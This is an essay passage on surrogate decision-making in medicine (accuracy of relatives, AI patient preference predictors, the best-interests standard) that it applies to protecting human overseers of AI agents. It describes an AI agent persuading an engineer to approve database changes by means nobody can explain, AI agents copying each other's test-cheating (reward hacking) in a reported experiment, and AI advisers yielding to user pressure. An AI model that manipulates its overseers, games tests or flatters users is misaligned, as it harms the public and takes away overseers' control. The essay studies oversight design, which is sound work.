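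A patient can name her own surrogate while she has capacity. If she loses capacity without naming one, most American states direct doctors to her relatives in a standard order. Both methods assume that people close to a patient know what she would want.

### How often surrogates are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested this assumption. In these studies, researchers described imaginary situations to patients, such as a stroke that left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and asked which treatments they would want. They separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

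Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives the law had assigned. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate. Worryingly, *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* found that earlier discussions made people more confident of deciding correctly for their partners, but did not find that they decided more faithfully.

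*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh for 68% accuracy if chance means tossing a coin. But a crude rule can match them. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz and colleagues tried predicting that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%, which is higher than 68% probably because these scenarios were easier than most. On average, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a rule based on what most Americans want.

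Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real life, where they are frightened, grieving and short of sleep. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates, so medical expertise is no substitute for knowing the patient.

The standard asks surrogates to choose as the patient would, and some of their errors occur because they also weigh other things. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. A cautious husband may know what his wife values and still take fewer risks for her than she would take herself.

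A patient's wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A daughter who remembers exactly what her father told her three years ago may therefore be wrong about what he would say today, and no one can find out because he is unconscious.

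### Reasons to keep surrogates anyway

Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that deciding for a dying relative can leave people with stress, guilt and lasting doubt about whether they chose correctly. If surrogates suffer from the task and are wrong a third of the time, accuracy cannot be the only reason for using them.

Shalowitz and colleagues mention respect for the family's place in the patient's life, the comfort some relatives may take from being involved, and the patient's own wishes about who should decide. The last seems the strongest. A woman who wants her husband to decide may want him to make the decision himself, not just guess what she would choose. If so, he has done what she asked even if he guesses wrong.

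It isn't clear how many patients feel this way. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% preferred their surrogates to decide, but the margin of error ran from 17% to 90%. The figure was 2% in one study and above 57% in the other three.

### Predicting patients with AI

If a crude rule can predict a patient's wishes as well as a spouse can, a better statistical method might be more accurate than a spouse. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what a patient would probably choose, based on traits such as age, religion and education. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first version that uses machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants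 in a survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on data typical of health records, and one on more detailed information about people's preferences. All three models made more accurate predictions than the participants' partners did.

Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a more personal tool, the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They would fine-tune (further train) a large language model on the patient's own emails, posts and records so that it worked as a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could question. Nobody has yet built and formally tested the full version. NUS Medicine's page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports good agreement in an early prototype, which learns from a person's answers to structured scenarios, but gives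 no sample size.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, an older model, without fine-tuning it. They built 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. They showed the model 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments and had it predict 20 more. In a further test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

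| Predictor | What it predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human surrogates (16 studies) | Treatment wishes in imaginary scenarios | 68% |
| Shalowitz and colleagues' simple rule | Wishes about life-saving treatment, in easier scenarios | 78.5% |
| Starke and colleagues' models | Whether someone would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4 in Cheng and colleagues' test | Choices between two treatments, by synthetic patients | 70.5% |
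| NUS Medicine's prototype | Agreement with participants | 86.7% |

The tasks differ too much for us to rank the methods by these figures, but the figures suggest that AI predictors are already about as accurate as relatives, which is a low standard.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed favoured using predictors. But the surrogates wanted to keep control of how the predictions were used, and some worried that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care.

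### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised predictor fails no matter what the patient has left behind. In her example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious and brain-damaged. If Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than living paralysed on a machine, the predictor would be unnecessary, because her family could read the message. They would also learn things that fine-tuning strips out, such as whom she was writing to, how long ago, and whether she was joking.

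If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the predictor will still produce an answer, but it will draw on patterns in the general population. Her family may think the answer reflects Alice, and they will find it even harder to doubt if the predictor writes in her style.

Marchegiani thinks real evidence of a patient's wishes is usually mixed. Alice might have spent years repeating her church's opposition to withdrawing life support and only recently told a friend she had doubts. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search a patient's records and show the family the patient's own words for and against treatment, with the date and source of each quote. She accepts that this would expose more of the private lives of the patient and their correspondents.

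Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) published the fullest reply to the predictor's critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a month before Marchegiani's article appeared. They defend the predictor and argue that only experiments can settle how accurate a P4 would be. They cite a study in which a model given interviews with people predicted their survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. Critics object that nobody could ever validate a prediction about an unconscious patient. Earp and colleagues reply that this is equally true of human surrogates, so the fair test is which method does better on people who can still answer.

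Marchegiani points out that the interview study gave the model each transcript directly, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on years of scattered text. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains a more serious problem with such figures. Most people give fairly similar answers to most questions, so a model can score well by predicting the average answer, without using any information about the individual. Across four datasets, AI predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in how people differed from the average, and using the average answer for everybody scored higher than the AI every time. That variation was not just noise, since 61% of it was stable in the one dataset where participants answered the same questions twice.

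This is good evidence for Marchegiani's claim about patients who left nothing relevant, but it also shows that she separates relevant evidence from none too sharply. Ahn and colleagues gave the same background records to a conventional statistical method, which could also learn from other people's answers to each question. In one dataset, it explained 15% of the variation, compared with 5% for the AI. So records that never mention life support can still contain faint clues about what someone would choose. Those clues are useful only when compared with data from other people, and Marchegiani could fairly object that a correlation is not one of Alice's values.

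That objection goes beyond accuracy. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who see an advance directive as an act of will as well as evidence of a preference. On this view, even a perfect prediction would have less authority than an instruction, and hospitals should put at least as much effort into helping people write instructions as into predicting their wishes. If a patient left only scattered remarks, Marchegiani's search tool looks like the better choice. If she left nothing, an estimate presented openly as what people like her tend to want would help her family more than an imitation of her voice.

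An AI stand-in can also change the person it is supposed to represent. *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, an Asia Research News article, describes a study of AI agents for planning future care. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant came to accept its reasoning. One of these participants said the agent had given her "words to describe what I'm feeling". She may have discovered something about herself, or she may have adopted the agent's opinion along with its words.

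### What a stand-in for an overseer would do

For the engineer, the counterfactual question is what she would have decided about the database if she had known the facts but the agent had not tried to persuade her. Her employer can check answers to this in a way no hospital can, by recording her decisions on a sample of requests before any agent has argued for them and measuring how well a colleague or a program predicts those decisions.

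The normative claim is much weaker in the engineer's case. Alice's wishes count because the life in question is hers, whereas the engineer's count because she is supposed to be good at judging database changes. Her employer mainly needs a sound decision, and a stand-in who predicted her perfectly would also repeat her mistakes. The best defence of inaccurate surrogates doesn't help either, since the people whose records are in the database never asked for her colleague to decide.

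Prediction could still serve as an alarm. A program trained on her decisions from before she worked with the agent could flag when she approves something she would once have refused. It would probably predict the average engineer's decisions better than hers, but that matters less here than it does for Alice. A more serious drawback is that anyone who wanted to persuade her could test arguments on a detailed model of her responses until one worked. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, notes a similar drawback of monitoring people for their own protection, since the capacity to observe them closely is also a form of power over them.

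The daughter in the care home understands the sedation on her mother's behalf and is not affected by it herself. The engineer may need a different person for each of these roles, because anyone who reads the agent's argument is also exposed to it. One person would read the exchange and explain what the agent was doing. The other would make the decision, seeing only the request and independently checked facts.

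### A colleague, an expert or another AI

A **colleague** who has not read the agent's messages is the natural person to decide in the overseer's place. He knows databases, so he can judge whether the change is safe without knowing how the agent persuaded her. But he depends on whoever gives him the facts, and if the agent writes his briefing, he is under its influence too. If he has spent months working with another copy of the same agent, he may already value caution less, for the same reasons she does. He also shares her deadlines and her manager.

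An **outside expert**, perhaps a psychologist who studies persuasion, is better suited to explaining the agent's influence. She could recognise flattery or a missing fact in the transcript, and compare the engineer's decisions with records of how the agent affected earlier users. Reading the transcript could expose her to the same influence, so she should not also have the power to approve the change. If no human could explain the influence, her training would help only with measuring its effects. Doctors' poor record at predicting patients' wishes is less of a worry here, because she doesn't need to know what the engineer would want.

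**Another AI system** could read everything the agent wrote, at any hour, and might notice patterns that people miss. As a surrogate, it would do more than help the engineer judge for herself, because its own verdict would count. But it can also be swayed. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI advisers on medical cases. By the fifth turn of a conversation, the advisers had switched their advice in 14.5% of cases when the patient was neutral and in 45.3% when the patient preferred inferior care. A caregiver's preference had nearly the same effect. An engineer whom the agent has already persuaded could press her AI surrogate in the same way, so the agent might influence the surrogate without ever communicating with it.

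Telling an AI system to act as a cautious engineer may not help for long. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites simulated debates in which AI agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the model's default opinions. In other simulated debates, groups of AI agents converged more strongly than groups of people.

| Stand-in | Tells harmful effects from good ones | Independent of the influencer | Out of its reach | Able to stop it |
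|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed colleague | Can judge the request, but not the influence | Yes, though he shares the engineer's deadlines | Only if he avoids the agent's messages and has not worked with it for long | Yes, if the change needs his signature |
| Outside expert | Partly, from transcripts and records of earlier effects | Depends on who pays her | No, once she reads the transcripts | Rarely, since she usually only advises |
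| Another AI system | Possibly, but unproven | Doubtful, especially with the same model or developer | Doubtful | Yes, if it can hold a request |

None of these surrogates meets all four conditions alone. A colleague who decides and an expert who explains would together meet most of the conditions, as long as the expert passes on findings and not the agent's wording. The AI system could safely hold a request until a person looks at it. If it could also approve requests, the employer would have replaced the human overseer with a second AI system that also needs oversight.

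### How much three judges add

An employer might hope to make up for the weakness of each stand-in by using several. Suppose each is right 68% of the time, borrowing the figure for human surrogates purely as an illustration. If three of them judge independently and the majority decides, the chance of a correct decision is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are:

0.68³ + 3 × 0.68² × 0.32 = 0.314 + 0.444 = 0.758

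If three judges are each right 68% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 76% of the time. With five judges, the majority is right about 81% of the time. All of this gain comes from independence. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 68% of the time, the same as one judge. If they share a single answer on half the requests and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right about 72% of the time.

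A majority vote gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but approving a dangerous change is usually worse than delaying a safe one, so the employer could require all three judges to approve. The table assumes that each judge is right 68% of the time for both safe and dangerous requests.

| Rule | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 32% | 68% |
| Majority of three, independent | 24% | 76% |
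| All three must approve, independent | 3% | 31% |
| Either rule, if all three err together | 32% | 68% |

Requiring unanimity among independent judges stops nearly every dangerous change, but it also blocks more than two thirds of the safe ones. With judges this inaccurate, the work would come to a halt. With better judges, the protection could be worth the delay. When the judges make the same mistakes together, requiring unanimity adds no protection, and an employer who looked only at the number of signatures would not know that this had happened.

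### When AI systems copy each other

Copies of one model may overlook the same problems, as two debaters can. Systems that behave well when tested separately can also come to share bad behaviour by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

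In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could open a record of each other's work, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbours' work without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

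Seeing the code was enough to lead other agents to cheat, without any agent arguing for it. In one experiment the cheater also sent its teammates a message endorsing the cheat, and this made no difference. A shared log of earlier verdicts could therefore undo the independence of an employer's three AI judges, even if no judge tried to persuade another. One lenient approval, marked as accepted, might show the other judges what passes.

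That is an extrapolation, because Vaid studied agents writing code, not judges of an agent's influence on people. Some of the results are encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a system in a separate checking role can keep its standards. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents whose teammates' cheats the reviewer had been rejecting went on to cheat.

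Warnings from honest agents helped greatly when nobody had yet accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record included an accepted cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. But exposure to the earlier cheat made little difference when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes and faced a new problem.

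An employer could use these results by giving AI judges separate records, starting each one fresh, and choosing models from different developers. It could then measure how independent the judges are. If each judge wrongly approves 10% of planted dangerous requests, two independent judges should both approve about 1% of them. If both approve the same 8%, the second judge adds very little.

### Who protects the protector

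If an AI system protects the engineer, somebody has to check that system, and will do so largely by reading what it writes. A third system that checked the second would also need checking. Human protectors don't fully solve this problem, because a colleague who has worked with the agent for months may also need a checker. In medicine, the chain of checkers is usually short because it soon reaches someone the drug has not affected.

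The law has long dealt with a milder version of this problem. A client often can't tell whether her lawyer's advice is good, and if she hires a second lawyer to check it, she has the same trouble judging the second. Lawyers, doctors and trustees therefore owe **fiduciary duties** to act in the interests of someone who depends on their judgment. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) explains that the central duty, loyalty, forbids them to use their position for their own gain at the client's expense without her consent.

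Lange argues that developers of AI assistants owe such duties to their long-term users. Along with loyalty, he lists care, good faith and candour. A conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it does no harm. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgment while she has such a conflict. A fiduciary must remove a conflict if she can, and otherwise keep it from affecting her judgment. If she can do neither, she must give up the activity.

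This approach suits influence that nobody can follow, since a court can see that the trustee stood to gain without understanding her reasoning. Likewise, the engineer's employer doesn't need to know why the agent's messages work to object that the agent's developer rewarded it for winning approvals. The developer could remove the conflict by rewarding something else, such as whether the approved changes turned out well, or try to neutralise it by having people with no stake in approvals design the training and tests. If neither works, the agent could be allowed to submit only the command and the relevant files, with no argument for approval.

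Lange thinks a conflict of interest is harder to neutralise with AI than with a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas developers may train an assistant on a measure that serves their own interests. Correcting the assistant's behaviour afterwards doesn't remove that conflict.

Erickson considers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone a duty, and answers that the companies that design and deploy it can. That seems right, so the duty of loyalty has to apply to those companies. A court can make them pay damages, but an AI surrogate has nothing to lose, so calling it a fiduciary would mean little unless someone were accountable for what it did.

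The engineer's stand-in should also be loyal to the right people, those whose records are in the database. Lange's duties, however, protect the individual user, and an engineer who wants the request finished by five o'clock might be happy with a surrogate that approves it. Lange notes that employment doesn't by itself create fiduciary duties, so the engineer's employer would have to write the obligation to those people into the colleague's job and make sure that his pay and promotion don't depend on how many changes go through.

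Even then, loyalty would only make the colleague independent. The agent's arguments can still persuade him when he has nothing to gain, so the employer also has to keep them from him until he has decided.

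## The best-interests standard

Sometimes a surrogate has no evidence of what the patient would have wanted. Lizbeth Young, a 70-year-old woman in Florida with advanced dementia, was in hospital in 2020 when a public guardian asked a court to let doctors withdraw her feeding tube. Johnson and Cerminara report in *Best Interests and Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment* that her sister had last seen her four years earlier and that her adult children had not spoken to her in decades. Nobody knew what Young would have chosen, so the question became what was best for her.

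Under the best-interests standard, "best" means best for the patient, which doesn't fit an engineer who approves a database change, because she isn't deciding about herself. The standard still looks more suitable than substituted judgment in one respect, since an employer who needs a stand-in for an overseer wants the best decision rather than the one she would have made.

### From general goods to the patient's own values

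Buchanan and Brock define the standard as "acting so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, quotes this definition and thinks hardly any parent could meet it. A parent who takes a child along on a drive to buy coffee exposes the child to some risk for the parent's own benefit, and nobody thinks the parent should stay at home.

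Loretta Kopelman defends the standard but doesn't take it so literally. She distinguishes three uses of it: as a threshold for intervening, for example in cases of child abuse; as an ideal to guide policy; and as a test of reasonableness for practical decisions. In a practical decision, a surrogate has to focus on the patient and choose sensibly among the available options, while allowing for the other people in the patient's life. Kopelman argues in *The Best Interests Standard for Incompetent or Incapacitated Persons of All Ages* (2007) that the same guidance should apply to everyone who lacks capacity. She also cites a review of court decisions in which "best interest" often meant what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want.

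A surrogate can work out what is good for a patient from things almost everybody values, such as freedom from pain, or from the patient's own values. The two can conflict, because many people with chronic pain still want treatment that prolongs their lives. Johnson and Cerminara explain that American courts usually turn to best interests as a last resort, when they don't know the patient's values, so they have to rely on what almost everybody values. In England and Wales, the standard governs every decision for a person who lacks capacity, and the person's own wishes and values count towards their interests.

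### The checklist in section 4

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define best interests. Section 4 lists what anyone who decides for a person without capacity must do:

- consider all the relevant circumstances, and not decide merely from her age, appearance, condition or behaviour
- consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when
- encourage and help her to take part, as far as is reasonably practicable
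- if the treatment would keep her alive, not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death
- consider her past and present wishes and feelings (especially anything she wrote while she had capacity), the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and anything else she would have taken into account
- consult, where practicable and appropriate, anyone she has named, her carers, others interested in her welfare, and any attorney or court-appointed deputy

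Someone who does all this, and reasonably believes that the decision is in the best interests of the person concerned, has complied. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* call the test objective, distinguish it from substituted judgment, and give no item priority over the others.

Judges therefore have to weigh the factors themselves, often by drawing up a balance sheet. Szerletics, in *Best interests decision-making under the Mental Capacity Act*, describes how a single factor can acquire "magnetic importance" and settle a case. One judge held that the weight of a patient's wishes depends on how close she is to having capacity, how strongly and consistently she expresses them, how knowing that others had overruled them would affect her, how sensible and workable they are, and how well they fit her other interests.

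That leaves a lot of discretion. Johnson and Cerminara compare two English cases about minimally conscious women, who showed only slight and inconsistent signs of awareness. Both women had told their families they would not want to live in a severely disabled or dependent state, and both judges used a balance sheet. One judge gave decisive weight to preserving life and refused to let doctors withdraw the feeding tube. A few years later, the other relied on the family's account of the woman's views and allowed the withdrawal.

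Parts of the checklist would be useful for overseers. The item about regaining capacity is there partly because some decisions can wait, and an engineer whose judgment has suffered during a long exchange with an agent may recover it overnight. The concern behind the item about motives dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when, according to the jurist William Blackstone, the Lord Chancellor never put a mentally ill man in the care of his next heir, who would gain from his death. The heir usually managed the man's estate, though, because he had good reason to maintain it. Similarly, an agent's developer may be the right party to keep the agent running but not to judge whether an engineer's approval of its work was sound.

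### Bad enough to override

Diekema thinks best interests is the wrong standard when parents refuse treatment for a child. Parents have to balance one child's needs against those of the rest of the family, and no state makes them choose whatever is best for each child. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion may sincerely believe that it would deprive their child of salvation, so they can also appeal to the child's best interests. Diekema would ask instead whether the parents' decision significantly increases the risk of serious harm compared with the other options. If it doesn't, doctors and courts should tolerate it.

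He sets eight conditions for overriding parents:

1. Their refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent.
3. The treatment is necessary to prevent it.
4. The treatment has proved effective.
5. Its benefits outweigh its burdens by clearly more than those of the parents' choice, and it doesn't itself carry a significant risk of serious harm.
6. No option that is less intrusive and more acceptable to the parents would prevent the harm.
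7. The state would intervene in all similar cases, whatever the parents' reasons.
8. Most parents would agree that intervening was reasonable.

Overriding parents who refuse a transfusion that would save their child's life is easy to justify. Colin Newmark's case was harder. He had an aggressive lymphoma, and his parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy that gave him less than a 40% chance of survival. Refusing raised his risk of death from about 60% to 100%, which is certainly serious harm. But the treatment was also dangerous, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the parents' decision.

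Saunders (2020) notes that Diekema's argument has been influential enough for others to speak of a growing "harm consensus", though it has also come under attack. Diekema admits that the terms "serious" and "significant" are open to interpretation, but replies that they at least direct people to the right question. That is a fair reply about when to override somebody, but it offers little help to parents deciding what to choose.

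An employer also needs to know when to override its engineers' decisions. It can't re-examine all of them, but it could use a threshold to choose which ones to reopen. This threshold should be much lower than Diekema's. He sets his high because parents have a claim to raise their children in their own way, and because families suffer when the state interferes. An engineer has no similar claim to make moderately bad decisions about other people's records.

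### Vagueness and other people's values

The Scottish Law Commission rejected the phrase "best interests" in 1995 as too vague by itself and as giving too little weight to what people had wanted while they were capable. Scottish law on adults without capacity uses "benefit" instead, though that term isn't obviously clearer.

A more serious objection is that a standard this loose lets deciders apply their own values, or the majority's, while appearing objective. Johnson and Cerminara think this happens when courts assume that preserving life has a value that many patients would not give it. English judges have occasionally done this openly. In a case reported in 1992 about a woman who had never had capacity, the judge assumed that she would have been "a normal decent person" who followed the moral standards of the day. Another judge, deciding under the 2005 Act, thought that a surrogate should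 hardly ever make a choice they know is unwise, even if the person herself would have made it. Szerletics worries that people without capacity are then held to the wisest choice, while people with capacity are free to make imperfect ones.

Defenders reply that the objection expects too much precision. Bester, in *The best interest standard and children*, treats the standard as a general principle of medical ethics, not a formula. On his view, it gives doctors obligations that other considerations can outweigh. Courts can also limit the influence of majority values by putting the patient's own values first. The UK Supreme Court did so in the case of David James, when it held that the purpose of the best-interests test is "to consider matters from the patient's ...". Johnson and Cerminara object that a court can consider a patient's view and still overrule it. They would use best interests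 only when nobody can know or infer what the patient valued, and would have decision-makers stay as neutral as possible about values such as the sanctity of life.

Putting the patient's values first works well for adults who have left some evidence of them, but it can't guide decisions for a newborn. Whoever decides for the newborn has to use someone else's values, and should at least say whose they are. An employer faces a similar question when it decides what counts as sound oversight. If it measures its engineers by how many requests they clear in an hour, it has already decided, perhaps without noticing, that speed is a large part of good judgment.

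### Three interests

At least three interests are at stake when an AI system influences an overseer.

An overseer's **welfare** includes her health, career and peace of mind. Long hours with a system that flatters her or wears her down could harm it, and her employer has a duty to protect her from that harm, as from any other hazard at work.

An overseer, like anyone else, also has an interest in **judging for herself**, which informed consent protects. Even if influence leaves her happier and more successful, she may reasonably object to having someone else steer her mind.

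The overseer's job exists because of the **public's interest in a sound judgment**. This interest belongs to people other than the overseer, such as those whose records are in the database or those who will use the model a committee releases.

Nothing in clinical care closely matches the public's interest. English courts generally try not to count other people's interests directly. Szerletics describes a woman without capacity, known as Y, who was the best available bone marrow donor for her sick sister. The court allowed the donation only because it reasoned that Y herself would benefit, since her sister would live longer and go on supporting her. Vaccination is a closer comparison, since an unvaccinated child can infect others. But Diekema treats protecting others as a ground for state action separate from his argument about the child's own good. An overseer also has her authority so that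 she can do a job for the public, which is never the reason for treating a child.

A surrogate who applied section 4 to the engineer would therefore look at the wrong things, such as her stress, her record at work and her wish to finish by five. He might never consider the people in the database.

### The right decision by unknown means

Suppose a flaw is exposing customers' records and an AI agent proposes a fix. The engineer who must approve it misreads a log and is about to refuse. The agent sends her a message, she changes her mind, and the fix works. Afterwards, the best psychologists in the world study the message and can't say why it persuaded her. Did anything go wrong?

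As far as her welfare is concerned, the message probably did not go against her best interests. It spared her the blame for a leak and did her no detectable harm. That judgment would change if such messages made her anxious or dependent over several months.

Her interest in judging for herself supports the opposite conclusion. She may have approved the fix without seeing any good reason to, yet her name is on the approval and she will have to defend it. How much this matters compared with a leak of thousands of records is a separate question, because her mistakes would harm the customers.

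The public's interest is harder to assess. Customers gained that afternoon, but they depend on the engineer because she might catch the agent's mistakes. An agent that can lead her to the right decision this way can presumably lead her to the wrong one too, including when it is honestly mistaken. Suppose an agent believes 1,000 changes are safe, but 50 are dangerous. Suppose also that the engineer, judging alone, would stop 40 of the dangerous changes and wrongly block a tenth of the safe ones.

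| | Safe changes blocked | Dangerous changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer judges alone | 95 of 950 | 10 of 50 |
| The agent always persuades her | 0 of 950 | 50 of 50 |

The agent's influence leads her to the right decision 95 times and to the wrong one 40 times. It does more harm than good if approving a dangerous change is more than about 2.4 times as bad as blocking a safe one (95 divided by 40), and wiping out irreplaceable records is surely far worse than that.

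If a better agent proposed only 2 dangerous changes in 1,000, the engineer alone would stop 1.6 of them on average and block about 100 safe ones. Her independence would then be worth keeping only if approving a dangerous change did more harm than wrongly blocking about 62 safe ones, which it wouldn't in many routine jobs. But someone has to establish that the rate really is 2 in 1,000, and they can't do that from approvals the agent itself produced. Nor can anyone tell at the time which cases of influence are harmless, so a policy of allowing unexplained influence whenever it leads to the right answer would in practice allow it whenever the agent rated its own answer as right.

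### What makes influence manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts the main definitions of manipulation into families, and whether the message to the engineer counts as manipulation depends on which family is used.

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine, but very little else does. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. But this definition excludes a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone, which is a familiar kind of manipulation and isn't hidden.

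Others define manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle's early version covers any attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for example by causing a false belief or unwarranted guilt. This covers Iago's treatment of Othello but again misses nagging. Still others count pressure as manipulation if it means that refusing has bad consequences but falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it plain that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take her pills.

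Another approach defines manipulation by how the influence relates to reasons. For Moti Gorin, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. For Michael Klenk, a manipulator need only disregard whether his method reveals any reasons to the target.

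| Manipulation as | Was the message to the engineer manipulation? |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, since neither she nor anyone else could see how it worked |
| Trickery | Not if everything she ended up believing and feeling was appropriate |
| Pressure | Only if it made refusing costly for her |
| Influence that fails to track reasons | Yes, if the agent would deliberately have sent something just as effective for a dangerous fix |
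| Disregard for reasons | Yes, if the agent used whatever worked |

Definitions of manipulation that require intent are also hard to apply to AI. A program might test many versions of a screen, keep the ones that get more people to buy something, and so arrive at a trick that nobody designed. One response is to say that only people manipulate and AI systems do something resembling it. Another is to hold the designer responsible for taking too little care. The second seems more useful for overseers, because an employer can find out what a developer rewarded an agent for, whether or not the agent intends anything.

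Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong, and whether it always is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say the friend did right on balance but should have used an honest method if there was one. The same verdict seems correct for the agent and the fix.

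Shlomo Cohen has given up on strict definitions of manipulation and identifies it by its resemblance to clear cases. Sophie Gibert argues that people can settle the important moral questions without defining it, and an employer can probably do the same. Of all these ideas, the failure to track reasons is the most useful when nobody can inspect the means of influence, because it has observable effects. An employer can test for them with planted requests, regardless of how the messages work.

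### Disclosure and reflection

Alan Strudler describes one sufficient sign of manipulation: the influence works only because the person is unaware of how it works. This suggests testing whether the influencer could disclose its method and still succeed. An agent that wrote "I have listed forty facts because long lists persuade people, whether or not the facts matter" might well fail to persuade. One that wrote "I am showing you the backup log because it proves that the backup works" would be no less persuasive for explaining its method.

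The disclosure test makes mistakes in both directions. The nagging teenager passes it. Some influences also survive disclosure without working through reasons, as the placebo effect did in Martin and Katz's pain experiment after they warned their volunteers. A method that nobody understands can't be disclosed, but a developer could still disclose its effect, for instance that messages in this style raise approvals by 15 percentage points for safe and dangerous requests alike. An overseer who would object to that effect has good grounds to complain if she wasn't told about it. It is less certain that telling her would protect her, given how well open persuasion worked in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

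The other test is **what the person would conclude after ideal reflection**. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses a version of it in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. It uses a hypothetical copy of the person who has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI system counsels the person if it moves her towards what the copy would conclude, and manipulates her if it moves her away. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has doubts, because the copy might go mad with unlimited time, the result of its reflection might not be well defined, and some people might never reach true beliefs through reflection.

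These doubts matter less for the engineer than for someone choosing how to live, because anyone with unlimited time to decide whether a backup works would test it. A committee deciding how much risk to the public is acceptable is in a worse position than the engineer, because reasonable people could reflect for ever and still disagree.

The message that nobody can explain fails the disclosure test, because nobody could tell the engineer how it worked, but it passes the reflection test, because she would have approved the fix if she had read the log properly. An overseer who cares about judging for herself will prefer the disclosure test. Customers may care more about reflection, but they can apply that test only once they know the right answer, and by then the engineer has made her decision. So the disclosure test is better to use in advance, even for the customers' sake.

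### What Article 5 bans

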